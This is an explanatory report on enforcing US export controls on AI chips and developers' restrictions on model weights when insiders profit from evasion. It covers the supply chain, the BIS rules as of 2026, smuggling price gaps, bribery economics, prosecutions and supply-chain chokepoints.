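# Enforcing restrictions on AI chips and models when insiders profit from evasion

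## What is restricted, and which insiders can let it through

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run large AI models. The United States uses export controls to restrict where these chips may go, mainly to keep the best ones out of China. Export controls are legal rules that forbid sending listed goods to certain places or users, or for certain uses, without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules, grants the licences and pursues breaches. AI developers also set their own restrictions on who may use their strongest models.

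The people who apply these restrictions have interests of their own. A licensing officer reads the application, a sales manager decides whether the buyer looks genuine, an auditor counts the machines, and an engineer holds the credentials to the model. Each is an insider, meaning someone whose job gives them power over a restricted good or the checks on it. Insider evasion is a breach that an insider commits, assists or deliberately overlooks. It becomes tempting when a forbidden buyer offers more than honest work pays.

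### From the chip designer to the remote user

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has its chips made by a very small number of contract factories. Customers install the chips in the form of servers. Each server is a heavy metal case that typically holds eight AI chips along with ordinary processors, memory and network links. A data centre stacks hundreds or thousands of servers in racks and wires them together, because training a large model takes far more than eight chips.

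AI chips may change hands several times between the factory and the data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others through distributors, of which only a few are large. Distributors rarely deal with the final customer and instead work through resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world.

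On the longest version of this route, Nvidia sells eight chips to a builder, which assembles them into a server and sells it to a distributor. The distributor sells it to a reseller in, for instance, Malaysia, and the reseller delivers it to a data centre there. The data centre's operator then rents out the computing, perhaps to a company in a third country whose staff never see the machine. By this point four firms have owned the server, and Nvidia may have a contract with only the first.

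Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a similar account to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, he conceded that smugglers had got computers with Nvidia chips into China, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. This account suits Nvidia because it places the smuggling several sales away from the company. Huang also said that servers often sit in their boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. This matters for inspectors because a boxed server is easy to move and nobody expects it to be running.

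People can use an AI model in two ways. Anyone with a copy of its weights, the numbers that constitute the trained model, can run it on their own servers without the developer's permission or knowledge. Everyone else sends requests to the developer's servers, which compute the answers without releasing the weights. The developer can refuse a request or close an account, but it has no comparable way to recall a copy of the weights.

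### Licences, lists and "knowledge"

An export licence permits a seller to send specified goods to a specified buyer for a specified use. The seller applies, and BIS decides together with other departments. The outcome depends heavily on which review policy applies. Applications normally fail under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review starts with no presumed outcome. The controls still apply after the first shipment, so moving a chip from Malaysia to China (a reexport) or from one owner to another within Malaysia (an in-country transfer) can also need a licence.

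In addition to the rules about places, the Entity List names companies and people to whom a seller may not ship specified goods without a licence. A committee decides who is on it. According to a December 2024 BIS rule, its members are Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury, and it can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or change one. When four departments vote, someone trying to buy influence would therefore need two of them to keep a firm off the list, but all four to get a listed firm removed.

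A company barred by name can set up another that isn't on the list. In September 2025 BIS extended its end-user controls to affiliates of certain listed parties. BIS (2025) then suspended the extension for a year from 10 November, and a later notice, which appears in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*, prolongs the suspension. For AI chips, a separate rule partly addresses the problem. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a seller needs a licence to supply any firm with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo ("Group D:5", which also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea), wherever the firm itself is located. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but a Malaysian company that merely buys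 on a Chinese company's behalf is harder to catch.

After shipment, the main instrument is the end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as the buyer said. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that chip controls rely on the abilities to verify users after the sale and to detect diversion (the movement of a good from its declared buyer or place to a forbidden one) through third countries, but do not provide them. BIS is not well placed to provide them either. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated, and they doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap.

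Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia or a server builder is not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless the company had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert them. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and treat wilful avoidance of the facts as evidence of that awareness. BIS's guidance to exporters adds that "red flags" in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and that a seller may not "self-blind" by avoiding information.

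Suppose a reseller orders a hundred servers and lists a freight forwarder's warehouse as their final destination, a standard red flag. If the builder asks about it, gets a credible, documented answer and then ships, it is probably safe, even if the servers later turn up in Shenzhen. If it ships without asking, it is in trouble, because its failure to ask counts against it. The builder is also safe if nothing about the order looked odd, so competent smugglers work to make their orders look ordinary.

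Foreign resellers are also liable, on the principle that "the law follows the goods", though enforcing the law against them can be difficult. BIS can impose civil penalties on its own, but a criminal case needs an indictment and an extradition, and tracing the goods through the records of a company in another country may be impractical without help from that country's government.

### The rules in December 2026

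For China the governing text is BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January. It sorts chips by memory bandwidth and by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200, at about 16,000 TPP, qualifies, and so does AMD's MI325X. The applicant has to certify, among other things, that:

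- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States for use there;
- the exports will delay no American order and divert no factory capacity from American users;
- an independent laboratory in the United States, with no financial interest in any party, will test each shipment, if need be on a sample that the laboratory itself chooses;
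- the Chinese recipient will screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

All more powerful chips stay under a presumption of denial, as does any sale outside China to a firm headquartered there. Oddly, such a firm therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia.

The practical value of this opening is unclear. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies and applies a 25% tariff to eligible chips passing through the United States. It also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, Colette Kress, interim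 chief executive in the days between Huang's removal and his reinstatement, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping these chips but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

The larger change that week was a rule that formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and puts new controls in its place. The Commerce Department announced it on 16 November, and BIS published it on 19 November. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and meets certain reporting duties. The controls previously applied mainly to shipments to China and to Chinese-headquartered firms, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS added the five countries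 because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. It will judge applications case by case, and the criteria include how effective the destination's own export controls are and how well the destination cooperates with BIS, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

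The same rule covers rented computing. A seller needs a licence for chips that it knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China or the other D:5 countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is the output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For these sales, BIS has also tightened the meaning of "knowledge". The seller must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls an operator's refusal to answer a red flag that the seller must resolve before shipping; Holland & Knight read the text more strictly, as a presumption that the seller knew.

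BIS's authority to regulate rented computing at all is open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and it had backed a bill to extend its powers. Congress is separately considering other chip bills, including one that would require chips to report their location.

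Restrictions on model weights, by contrast, have loosened. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the January 2025 rule, introduced an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The government never enforced that rule, and the November rule removed the control. The staff who guard a developer's weights today are therefore mostly enforcing company policy, backed by theft and trade secret law.

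### Who can let the goods through

Officials control permissions and findings. These officials include licensing officers and their superiors, the departments' delegates to the Entity List committee, the officers who carry out end-use checks, and customs staff in the transit countries. An official could sell an approval, a quicker decision, a vote, advance warning of an inspection, or a report that all was in order. Case-by-case review gives an official more to sell than a presumption of denial does, because a corrupt approval then looks much like an honest one. Superiors can also put pressure on staff without anyone being paid. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who allege that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Kessler has publicly defended the H200 policy as good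 for American technology, and asking for speed is not in itself a breach.

The staff of sellers and intermediaries control the machines and the paperwork. They are the broadest group, and include executives, salespeople, compliance officers, resellers, warehouse managers, data-centre operators and the auditors they let in. They can sell an allocation of scarce chips, a false end-user statement, a new label or a tour staged to convince inspectors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarises prosecutions of 14 people in which most of these services appear. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that a firm called Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, acted as the buyer of chips bound for China. In Houston, they allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with the label of a brand that does not exist. In a case against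 men linked to Super Micro, they allege that inspectors saw dummy servers; the company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant. Some defendants in the five cases have pleaded guilty, and in one case a court has excluded key evidence.

Employees and contractors of AI developers control the weights and the accounts. An engineer with the right access could sell a copy of the weights or the credentials needed to get one. Someone who vets customers could approve an account for a buyer who should not have it, or ignore signs that an approved customer is passing access on. Theft of weights can be harder to notice than theft of a server, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

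### Bribes, unasked questions and lawful interests

An insider can let a restricted good through without taking a bribe. In a bribe, someone pays an insider to break a rule, and both knowingly commit a crime. EconoTimes' account of the five cases doesn't mention any official taking money. This is weak evidence that the officials were honest, because well-hidden bribes leave little trace. There may also have been no licensing officer to bribe. The equipment in a Los Angeles case left the United States labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and prosecutors say neither destination required a licence at the time. The November rule adds a licensing officer's review for such shipments, but that officer could be bribed. The rule also makes an American headquarters valuable to smugglers, because a convincing one lets them avoid the licence requirement.

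A seller who suspects evasion but doesn't ask needs no payment beyond the ordinary profit on the sale. The law treats this deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but someone has to prove it, and inside a large company the relevant facts may be spread among several people, none of whom admits to knowing them all. Lawmakers who questioned Nvidia's leadership in December said that Huang had portrayed the general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. These statements show how hard it could be to establish whose knowledge counts, though they don't show that anyone at Nvidia deliberately ignored evasion.

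A conflict of interest can exist without any breach, and so falls outside insider evasion as defined here. A salesperson on commission has one, as does a politician whose donors sell chips. Huang told senators that he had given $25 million towards President Trump's White House ballroom, and The Korea Times quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen's charge that a "cozy, backscratching relation" had compromised national security. Huang maintains that Nvidia has complied with every export-control law. Both claims could be true, because a donor may lawfully press for looser rules, and a sale that those rules permit is not smuggling. Inspections and penalties for diversion do not address this kind of conflict, because it influences what the rules allow.

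## Estimating what evasion pays and how large a bribe it can fund

A smuggler who bribes an insider normally funds the bribe from the price gap, the difference between what a restricted good costs where it is legal and what it sells for where it is banned. Anyone who designs a check on insiders needs at least a rough estimate of this gap, because an inspector who turns down $5,000 may accept $500,000.

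### How a ban opens a price gap

Without a ban, a server would cost about the same in Shenzhen as in California, apart from freight and tax, because traders would buy in California and sell in Shenzhen until any larger difference disappeared. A ban makes this trade a crime. Fewer servers arrive, and buyers bid up the price until enough of them drop out. The price difference persists because the risk of prison deters most of the traders who would otherwise compete it away.

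The gap between the purchase price and the resale price limits what a smuggler can pay in bribes. One who buys a server for $550,000 and sells it for $1 million has $450,000 to cover freight, false papers, the risk of seizure, his own profit and every insider whose help he needs. A thief who takes a server from a warehouse is an exception, because he pays nothing for it and can share the whole resale price with the guard. A government that wants the chips for its own use might also pay more than any reseller could afford.

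The bribe will usually be well below the gap, because a smuggler pays an insider no more than the help is worth. Suppose customs officers seize one server in five, and each server sells for $1 million. An officer who can guarantee safe passage saves the smuggler $200,000 per server on average, so the smuggler has no reason to offer more. If the price rises to $3 million, the same guarantee is worth $600,000. But if a colleague on the next shift will do it for $20,000, the first officer can't charge much more than that.

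### What the servers have sold for

Press reports give prices, mostly from interviews with Chinese traders, for servers with eight Nvidia B200 or newer B300 chips. The United States bars both chips from China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, citing the Financial Times, put the premium on B200 servers at about 50% in July 2025. For the B300, The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report, covers late 2025 and April 2026, and Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, converts the earlier price into dollars. Two later reports cover the weeks after the November rule: Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* and Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), which repeats South China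 Morning Post figures.

| Date and chip | Price in China | Price in the United States | Gap | Gap as share of US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, B200 | $420,000–490,000 | $280,000–330,000 (implied) | $140,000–160,000 | 50% | Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2025, B300 | $589,000 | $500,000 | $90,000 | 18% | The Standard; Thubron |
| April 2026, B300 | $1 million | $550,000 | $450,000 | 82% | The Standard |
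| November 2026, B300 | $3 million | $550,000 | $2.45 million | 445% | Hindustan Times |
| Early December 2026, B300 | $3 million | $770,000–1.2 million | $1.8–2.2 million | 150–290% | Freedom Bunker |

The last two rows differ only because the sources disagree about the American price. The Chinese figures are also asking prices, and Hindustan Times warns that many of those advertising servers may be middlemen or scammers. It quotes an anonymous trader who claimed that people in the business had earned around $15 million a month. At November's price gap, that would require selling about six servers a month, so the claim is arithmetically possible, but nobody has verified it.

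A ban doesn't always create a price gap that smugglers can exploit. In 2024, GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* relayed a Financial Times finding that Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, an older restricted chip, compared with about $10 in the United States. Rents and purchase prices can diverge, and China may have imported many of those A100s before the ban. Still, someone smuggling in A100s to rent out that year would have had little money to bribe an inspector.

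Reuters's sources attributed the later rise to strong demand for computing and to a crackdown on smuggling, especially after the March prosecution of a Super Micro co-founder. By June, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, Chinese customs had also frozen imports of chips that the US government had approved. American enforcement therefore explains only part of the gap, but a smuggler can use the whole gap to fund bribes.

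### Why a crackdown can enrich smugglers

When the gap is $2 million per server, smugglers make less than that. In the model that Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) present in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, smugglers compete freely, and the price has to cover the legal cost of the good, the cost of hiding the trade, the goods lost to seizure and the punishment of smugglers who are caught.

For example, suppose a server costs $550,000, hiding the trade costs another $100,000, and the authorities seize one server in ten and fine the smuggler $1 million each time. Buying and moving ten servers then costs $6.5 million, the fine adds $1 million, and only nine servers reach a buyer, so smugglers break even at a price of $833,000 per server. That price is $283,000 more than they paid for the server, yet on average they make no profit. Smugglers who avoid seizure make $183,000 per server. If the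 fine doubles, the break-even price rises to $944,000 and their profit rises to $294,000. As Becker and colleagues point out, harsher punishment raises the profits of the smugglers who escape it.

Whether stricter enforcement shrinks the trade in money terms depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. Call it ε (a negative number), and let R be what buyers spend in total and c the smugglers' cost per unit, which equals the price in a competitive market. Then, for small changes:

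percentage change in R = (1 + ε) × percentage change in c

Becker and colleagues put ε for illegal drugs at about −0.5, which makes demand inelastic (ε between 0 and −1). If enforcement raises smugglers' costs by 10%, the price rises by 10%, the quantity falls by only 5%, and total spending rises by about 5%. With an ε of −1.5, the quantity would fall by 15% and spending by about 5%. So when demand is inelastic, a crackdown draws money and people into smuggling even though fewer goods get through.

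It isn't clear which case applies to AI chips. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reports that training a model on Chinese chips can take more time and engineering, so inelastic demand seems plausible at moderate prices. But The Insider's *WP*, a summary of a Washington Post investigation, cites a Shenzhen trader named Wu, who said that tighter supply would raise the price but that past a certain point demand would become very low, which would be bad for his business. Some buyers have already turned to renting.

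The price series can't settle the question, because demand was growing at the same time and the number of smuggled servers is unknown, but it does show how far the number sold would have had to fall for smugglers to lose out. Between late 2025 and April 2026 the price rose from about 4 million yuan to 7 million, so their revenue fell only if they sold at least 43% fewer servers. The money for bribes comes from the gap, which grew fivefold, so the number sold would have had to fall by more than 80% to shrink the total gap across all servers. With the lowest December estimate of the gap, the required fall since late 2025 is 95%. Much of the larger gap probably covers the greater cost and risk of smuggling. Some of that cost may be bribes, since a cooperative insider is worth more when the other routes are dangerous.

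Becker and colleagues conclude from their model that if demand is inelastic, a government should not enforce a prohibition at all unless the harm from additional use of the good exceeds the benefit to the user. This is an argument against the drug war, but a government that restricts AI chips for military reasons can accept the model and still enforce its ban, because it believes that a chip in the wrong hands does net harm. It would have to defend that belief for each kind of chip, and the case is weaker for older ones.

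They also find that a tax on legal sales can sometimes reduce consumption more than the best affordable enforcement of a ban. The 25% tariff on licensed H200 chips works partly this way. If Chinese buyers could get as many H200s as they wanted at the American price plus 25%, no smuggler could charge much more than that, and the government would collect money that now pays for smuggling. But this works only for chips that buyers can get. H200 deliveries are held up and the more powerful B300 is still banned, so for now the tariff does little to shrink the largest price gaps.

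### Deals in which nobody complains

A bribe is easier to hide when both sides are happy with it. Shleifer and Vishny's *Corruption* (1993), as described in University of Oslo lecture slides, distinguishes two kinds of bribery. "Without theft", the official charges the normal government price and demands a bribe on top. "With theft", the official passes nothing on to the government, so the buyer may pay less than the official price.

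If a permit costs $1,000, an official who charges an extra $300 leaves the applicant $300 worse off and with a reason to report it. An official who instead hands over the permit for $600 and keeps the money leaves the applicant $400 better off. The government loses $1,000, and the two people who know about it both gain.

Selling an illegal export approval resembles corruption with theft, even though it involves hardly any government money. The smuggler gets a permission that no honest official would give, the official gets the bribe, and the policy is weakened. By contrast, an honest exporter told to pay a bribe for a licence it deserves has every reason to complain, and a government that listens to exporters will hear about it. A complaints line will rarely uncover the sale of approvals to smugglers, because both parties benefit, so evidence has to come from audits, colleagues or a participant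 who changes sides.

Shleifer and Vishny stress that competition makes the problem worse. A reseller who buys approvals can fill orders that an honest rival must refuse, so the rival has to buy approvals too or lose the business. They also argue that secrecy makes corruption more damaging than a tax. An importer who pays a tax can then trade openly, while a chip smuggler spends money on shell companies and indirect shipping routes, and the buyer gets a machine that Nvidia says it will not service.

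### When honesty pays

How much must an official stand to lose before a bribe stops being attractive? Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, gave the classic answer, which Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, notes for an economics course at MIT, reduces to a few lines. The version below adds a fine to his. It uses these symbols:

- w is the official's wage in the job;
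- v is the wage the same person could earn elsewhere;
- b is the bribe;
- p is the probability that the authorities detect and punish the official for taking it;
- F is the fine, or the sum of money that would hurt as much as whatever other punishment follows, including prison.

An honest official receives w. A corrupt one has a probability 1 − p of receiving w + b. With probability p, the official loses both the job and the bribe, earns v elsewhere and pays F. An official who cares only about money stays honest if honesty pays at least as well on average:

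w ≥ p(v − F) + (1 − p)(w + b)

Subtracting (1 − p)w from both sides leaves pw ≥ p(v − F) + (1 − p)b. Dividing by p and moving v and F to the left gives the honesty condition:

w − v + F ≥ b(1 − p)/p

The left side is what the official loses if caught, apart from the bribe. The right side is the bribe multiplied by the odds of not being caught. For a bribe of $100,000 and a detection probability of 0.1, those odds are nine to one, so the wage premium (w − v) and the fine must together reach $900,000. If the official can hide the bribe and keep it after being caught, the total must reach $1 million.

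The required sum depends heavily on the probability of detection, p. It is $100,000 when p is 0.5, $400,000 when p is 0.2, and $9.9 million when p is 0.01, which no salary or fine will plausibly cover. The relevant p is also lower than the chance of an inspection. Olken notes that even when an audit is certain, punishment may not be, because auditors may find irregularities without finding proof of a crime.

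An official who loses the job loses the wage premium for every remaining year of work. Someone who earns $20,000 a year more than the market would pay and has twenty years left to work would lose $400,000 (ignoring interest). A colleague who retires next year would lose $20,000 plus any forfeited pension. A uniform salary therefore deters bribe-taking much more among officials with many working years left than among those close to retirement.

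Raising F looks cheaper than raising wages or hiring auditors, but most officials don't have $900,000, so beyond some point the punishment has to be prison. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* adds that ideas of fairness and constitutional limits restrict how far governments can push punishments out of proportion to the crime.

According to Olken, Becker and Stigler proposed that the state offset the cost of high wages by charging each new official an entry fee equal to the future wage premium. Officials would then earn only a market wage overall, but would still have a lot to lose if they were dismissed. In theory, the state could cut audits to almost nothing if it raised the fee and the wage to match. But it would be tempted to dismiss honest officials and sell their jobs again.

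The condition also treats p as fixed, but it may vary. Olken considers an office where detection depends on colleagues, so p equals the share of them who are honest. Suppose the bribe and the wage premium are both worth $100,000 and there is no fine. While more than half the office is honest, p exceeds 0.5, taking bribes doesn't pay, and corruption tends to die out. Once more than half is corrupt, p falls below 0.5 and the remaining honest officials gain by joining in. The same salaries can therefore sustain either a clean office or a corrupt one, and a temporary crackdown can have a lasting effect if it leaves more than half the office honest.

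### An example with 27 servers

Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, a California computer dealer, of smuggling servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the indictment cites an order for 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. The newspaper could not reach Lui for comment, and the court documents listed no lawyer for him.

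At the 50% premium of July 2025, the price gap would be about $141,000 per server, or $3.8 million for the lot. The gap for the lot would be $1.4 million at the 18% premium of late 2025 and $6.2 million at the 82% premium of April 2026. These figures only indicate how much money a lot of this size could make available. They are not estimates of what Lui earned, because the premiums are for newer chips and prosecutors say that he and others shipped servers in 2023 and 2024, according to NDTV Profit.

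Nvidia responded to the charges by calling smuggling "a losing proposition". That is surely right for someone facing more than 20 years in prison, but it is less obvious for someone deciding whether to start. With a $3.8 million gap and one lot in ten seized, a smuggler would still have an average of about $2.7 million per lot to cover bribes, other costs and the risk of punishment.

To compare this with honest pay, assume for illustration that an inspector earns $120,000 a year and a salesperson earns a 1% commission. If the smuggler offers the inspector a tenth of the $3.8 million, the bribe is $380,000, or more than three years' salary. In a transit country where inspectors earn $20,000 a year, the same bribe is 19 years' salary.

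With p at 0.1, the honesty condition requires the American inspector to have $3.4 million at stake. A wage premium of $20,000 a year over twenty years supplies $400,000 of that, and no realistic pay rise could supply the rest, so the punishment would have to feel like a loss of $3 million. If better detection raises p to 0.5, the required sum falls to $380,000, which the wage premium alone covers.

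The salesperson's commission on the lot is $76,000. It enters the condition as a bribe would, since the salesperson gives it up by refusing the order. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the salesperson must stand to lose $684,000 for refusal to be the better choice. Commissions may be a more serious problem than bribes, because the smuggler has to find a corrupt inspector and risk approaching an honest one, whereas every salesperson on commission already has a reason to close the sale.

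An inspector's chance of being caught at least once rises with each shipment. Prosecutors put the whole alleged scheme at more than $300 million, equivalent to about forty such lots. If each lot carried an independent 10% chance of detection, an inspector who passed all forty would have only a 1.5% chance of never getting caught. A smuggler with a large, lasting business therefore needs either insiders whose risk per shipment is far below 10% or a steady supply of new insiders.

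### Whether a ban that leaks has failed

Even if some chips get through, a ban can reduce how many arrive, raise their price and delay them. So the large profits insiders can make don't mean the ban must fail, though people often cite American alcohol Prohibition to argue that they do.

All three seem to be happening in China. A company with $300 million could buy about 545 B300 servers at $550,000 each, but only 100 at $3 million each. Resellers told the South China Morning Post that delivery took several weeks or longer, and one in Shenzhen said that B300 servers had long been out of stock to buy or rent, leaving the H200, H100 and A100 as the best alternatives, according to Freedom Bunker. Servers built on the A100, by then a five-year-old chip, had roughly tripled in price by June, to as much as $82,000, and some firms were modifying gaming chips for AI work, Tom's Hardware reported.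 Companies that could easily get smuggled B300s would have little reason to use these alternatives.

The pessimistic argument would work if corrupt insiders were plentiful, each could let through any number of servers, and the risk per server stayed low as the volume grew. Smugglers would then keep expanding, and their competition would push the Chinese price down towards the American price plus freight and a modest bribe. A gap of $2 million suggests that at least one of these assumptions is false, unless the gap is too new for smugglers to have responded. The November prices are recent enough for this to be a real possibility.

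The honesty condition also implicitly assumes that officials weigh only money. Many people would refuse a bribe even if nobody could ever find out, so the $900,000 is irrelevant to them. But a smuggler needs only a few who are willing, and will look for them. Conversely, a foreign intelligence service may be able to blackmail an insider into cooperating for no money at all.

The purpose of the ban matters as much as these numbers. If the aim is to limit China's total computing power, a leak of several thousand servers may be tolerable when the alternative is several hundred thousand. But a high price does much less to keep chips from one particular user, because scarce chips go to whoever pays most. The Korea Times quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying that Chinese developers still train their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. Fifty B300 servers would cost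 a military laboratory $150 million at December's prices, which is not very much for a state, though it would be a lot for a start-up.

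## Choosing where in the supply chain to apply the control

Governments can't closely watch everyone who handles an AI chip, so they have to decide where to put their strictest checks. The usual candidate is a chokepoint, a stage of production with so few suppliers that controlling them controls the supply.

### Where the chain narrows and where it widens

Production begins with lithography machines, which project the pattern of a circuit onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. A contract factory, or foundry, uses these machines to print each wafer with dozens of dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing. A packaging plant then mounts the dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), without which the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

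| Stage | Main suppliers outside China, 2026 |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography | One: ASML |
| Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography | Three: ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Leading-edge manufacture | Three: TSMC, Samsung, Intel; TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | A handful, including TSMC, ASE and Amkor |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD and a few others, plus cloud companies that design for themselves |
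| Server building | Perhaps a dozen large firms, including Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo |
| Distribution | A few large firms |
| Resale | Many small firms around the world |

An EUV machine would be very hard to hide. ASML sells a few dozen a year, each about the size of a bus, and its engineers keep visiting to maintain them. Chips can usually fit in a shoebox, according to a description quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025). But a control on machines works slowly, because it limits how many chips China can make in future years and does nothing about a finished server in Malaysia.

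Alcohol and drugs have no comparable narrow stage. Anyone with sugar, yeast and a still can make spirits, and poppies grow in many countries. When a ban pushes up the price, new producers enter, and police who close one laboratory have many left to find. A $2 million price gap on a server can also attract new smugglers, but they can only redirect chips already made by a few known factories, such as TSMC's, because a new leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. The exception is China's government, which can pay for such factories.

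### What an enforcer gains from a narrow stage

An enforcer can spend far more on each supplier when there are only a few. With $10 million for audits, an agency could spend $10,000 on each of 1,000 resellers or $3.3 million on each of three memory makers. Smugglers also have fewer firms to try. If one firm in a hundred would cheat, the chance that at least one would is above 99.99% among 1,000 resellers but about 3% among three memory makers.

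Production records provide another check. If a foundry processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each, and 70% of the dies work, it should have 420,000 good dies. Nvidia's H200 uses one die and six stacks of HBM, so the packager should receive 2.52 million stacks. If the packager reports only 400,000 finished chips, then 20,000 dies are missing, along with 120,000 stacks that another company's records show as delivered. A thief at the foundry would need help elsewhere to make the records match. Small thefts could still go unnoticed, because a foundry's yield varies. By reporting a yield of 68% instead of 70%, an insider could write off 12,000 good dies as defective.

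This kind of accounting detects missing chips, but not chips delivered to a buyer who lied about who they were for.

A supplier with few rivals can also credibly threaten to stop selling. If Dell drops a reseller, it can try Lenovo, but a chip designer may not find another manufacturer to replace TSMC. The US government can make a similar threat to foreign suppliers through the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export controls to certain foreign goods made with American technology. Lind and Mastanduno quote the analyst Emily Kilcrease, who says that virtually no chip can be made anywhere without some American tools or design software.

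### The price of relying on a few firms

An insider at a chokepoint is worth more to a smuggler than one elsewhere in the supply chain. A dishonest reseller can divert the servers it buys, whereas someone who approves customers at a foundry could let through hundreds of thousands of dies. Suppose a front company would pay $10 million for such an approval. Under the honesty condition, the employee must stand to lose $90 million if the probability of detection is 0.1, but only about $1.1 million if it is 0.9. A chokepoint is therefore safe only if the enforcer checks its insiders intensively, which is feasible because there are few of them.

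Licensing officials are in a similar position when the applicant is a dominant chip designer. House Foreign Affairs Committee documents show that the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to *美國核准AI晶片銷陸引爆國會調查 台積電對陸先進製程訂單踩煞車*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News. Tencent's share was 150,000, enough for 18,750 servers. These figures show how many chips one licensing office can release, though they count approvals rather than shipments and aren't evidence of bribery.

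Dominant firms are also hard to punish. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a large American supplier of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252.5 million to settle BIS's allegations that it had sent equipment to SMIC, China's largest foundry, without the required licences. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* describes 56 violations between 2020 and 2022, involving equipment worth about $126 million. The company shipped partly built machines from Massachusetts to South Korea, finished them there and sent them on to China. It apparently believed that the work in Korea took the machines outside American controls, but BIS disagreed. BIS also cited internal messages in which staff worried that SMIC would turn to competitors.

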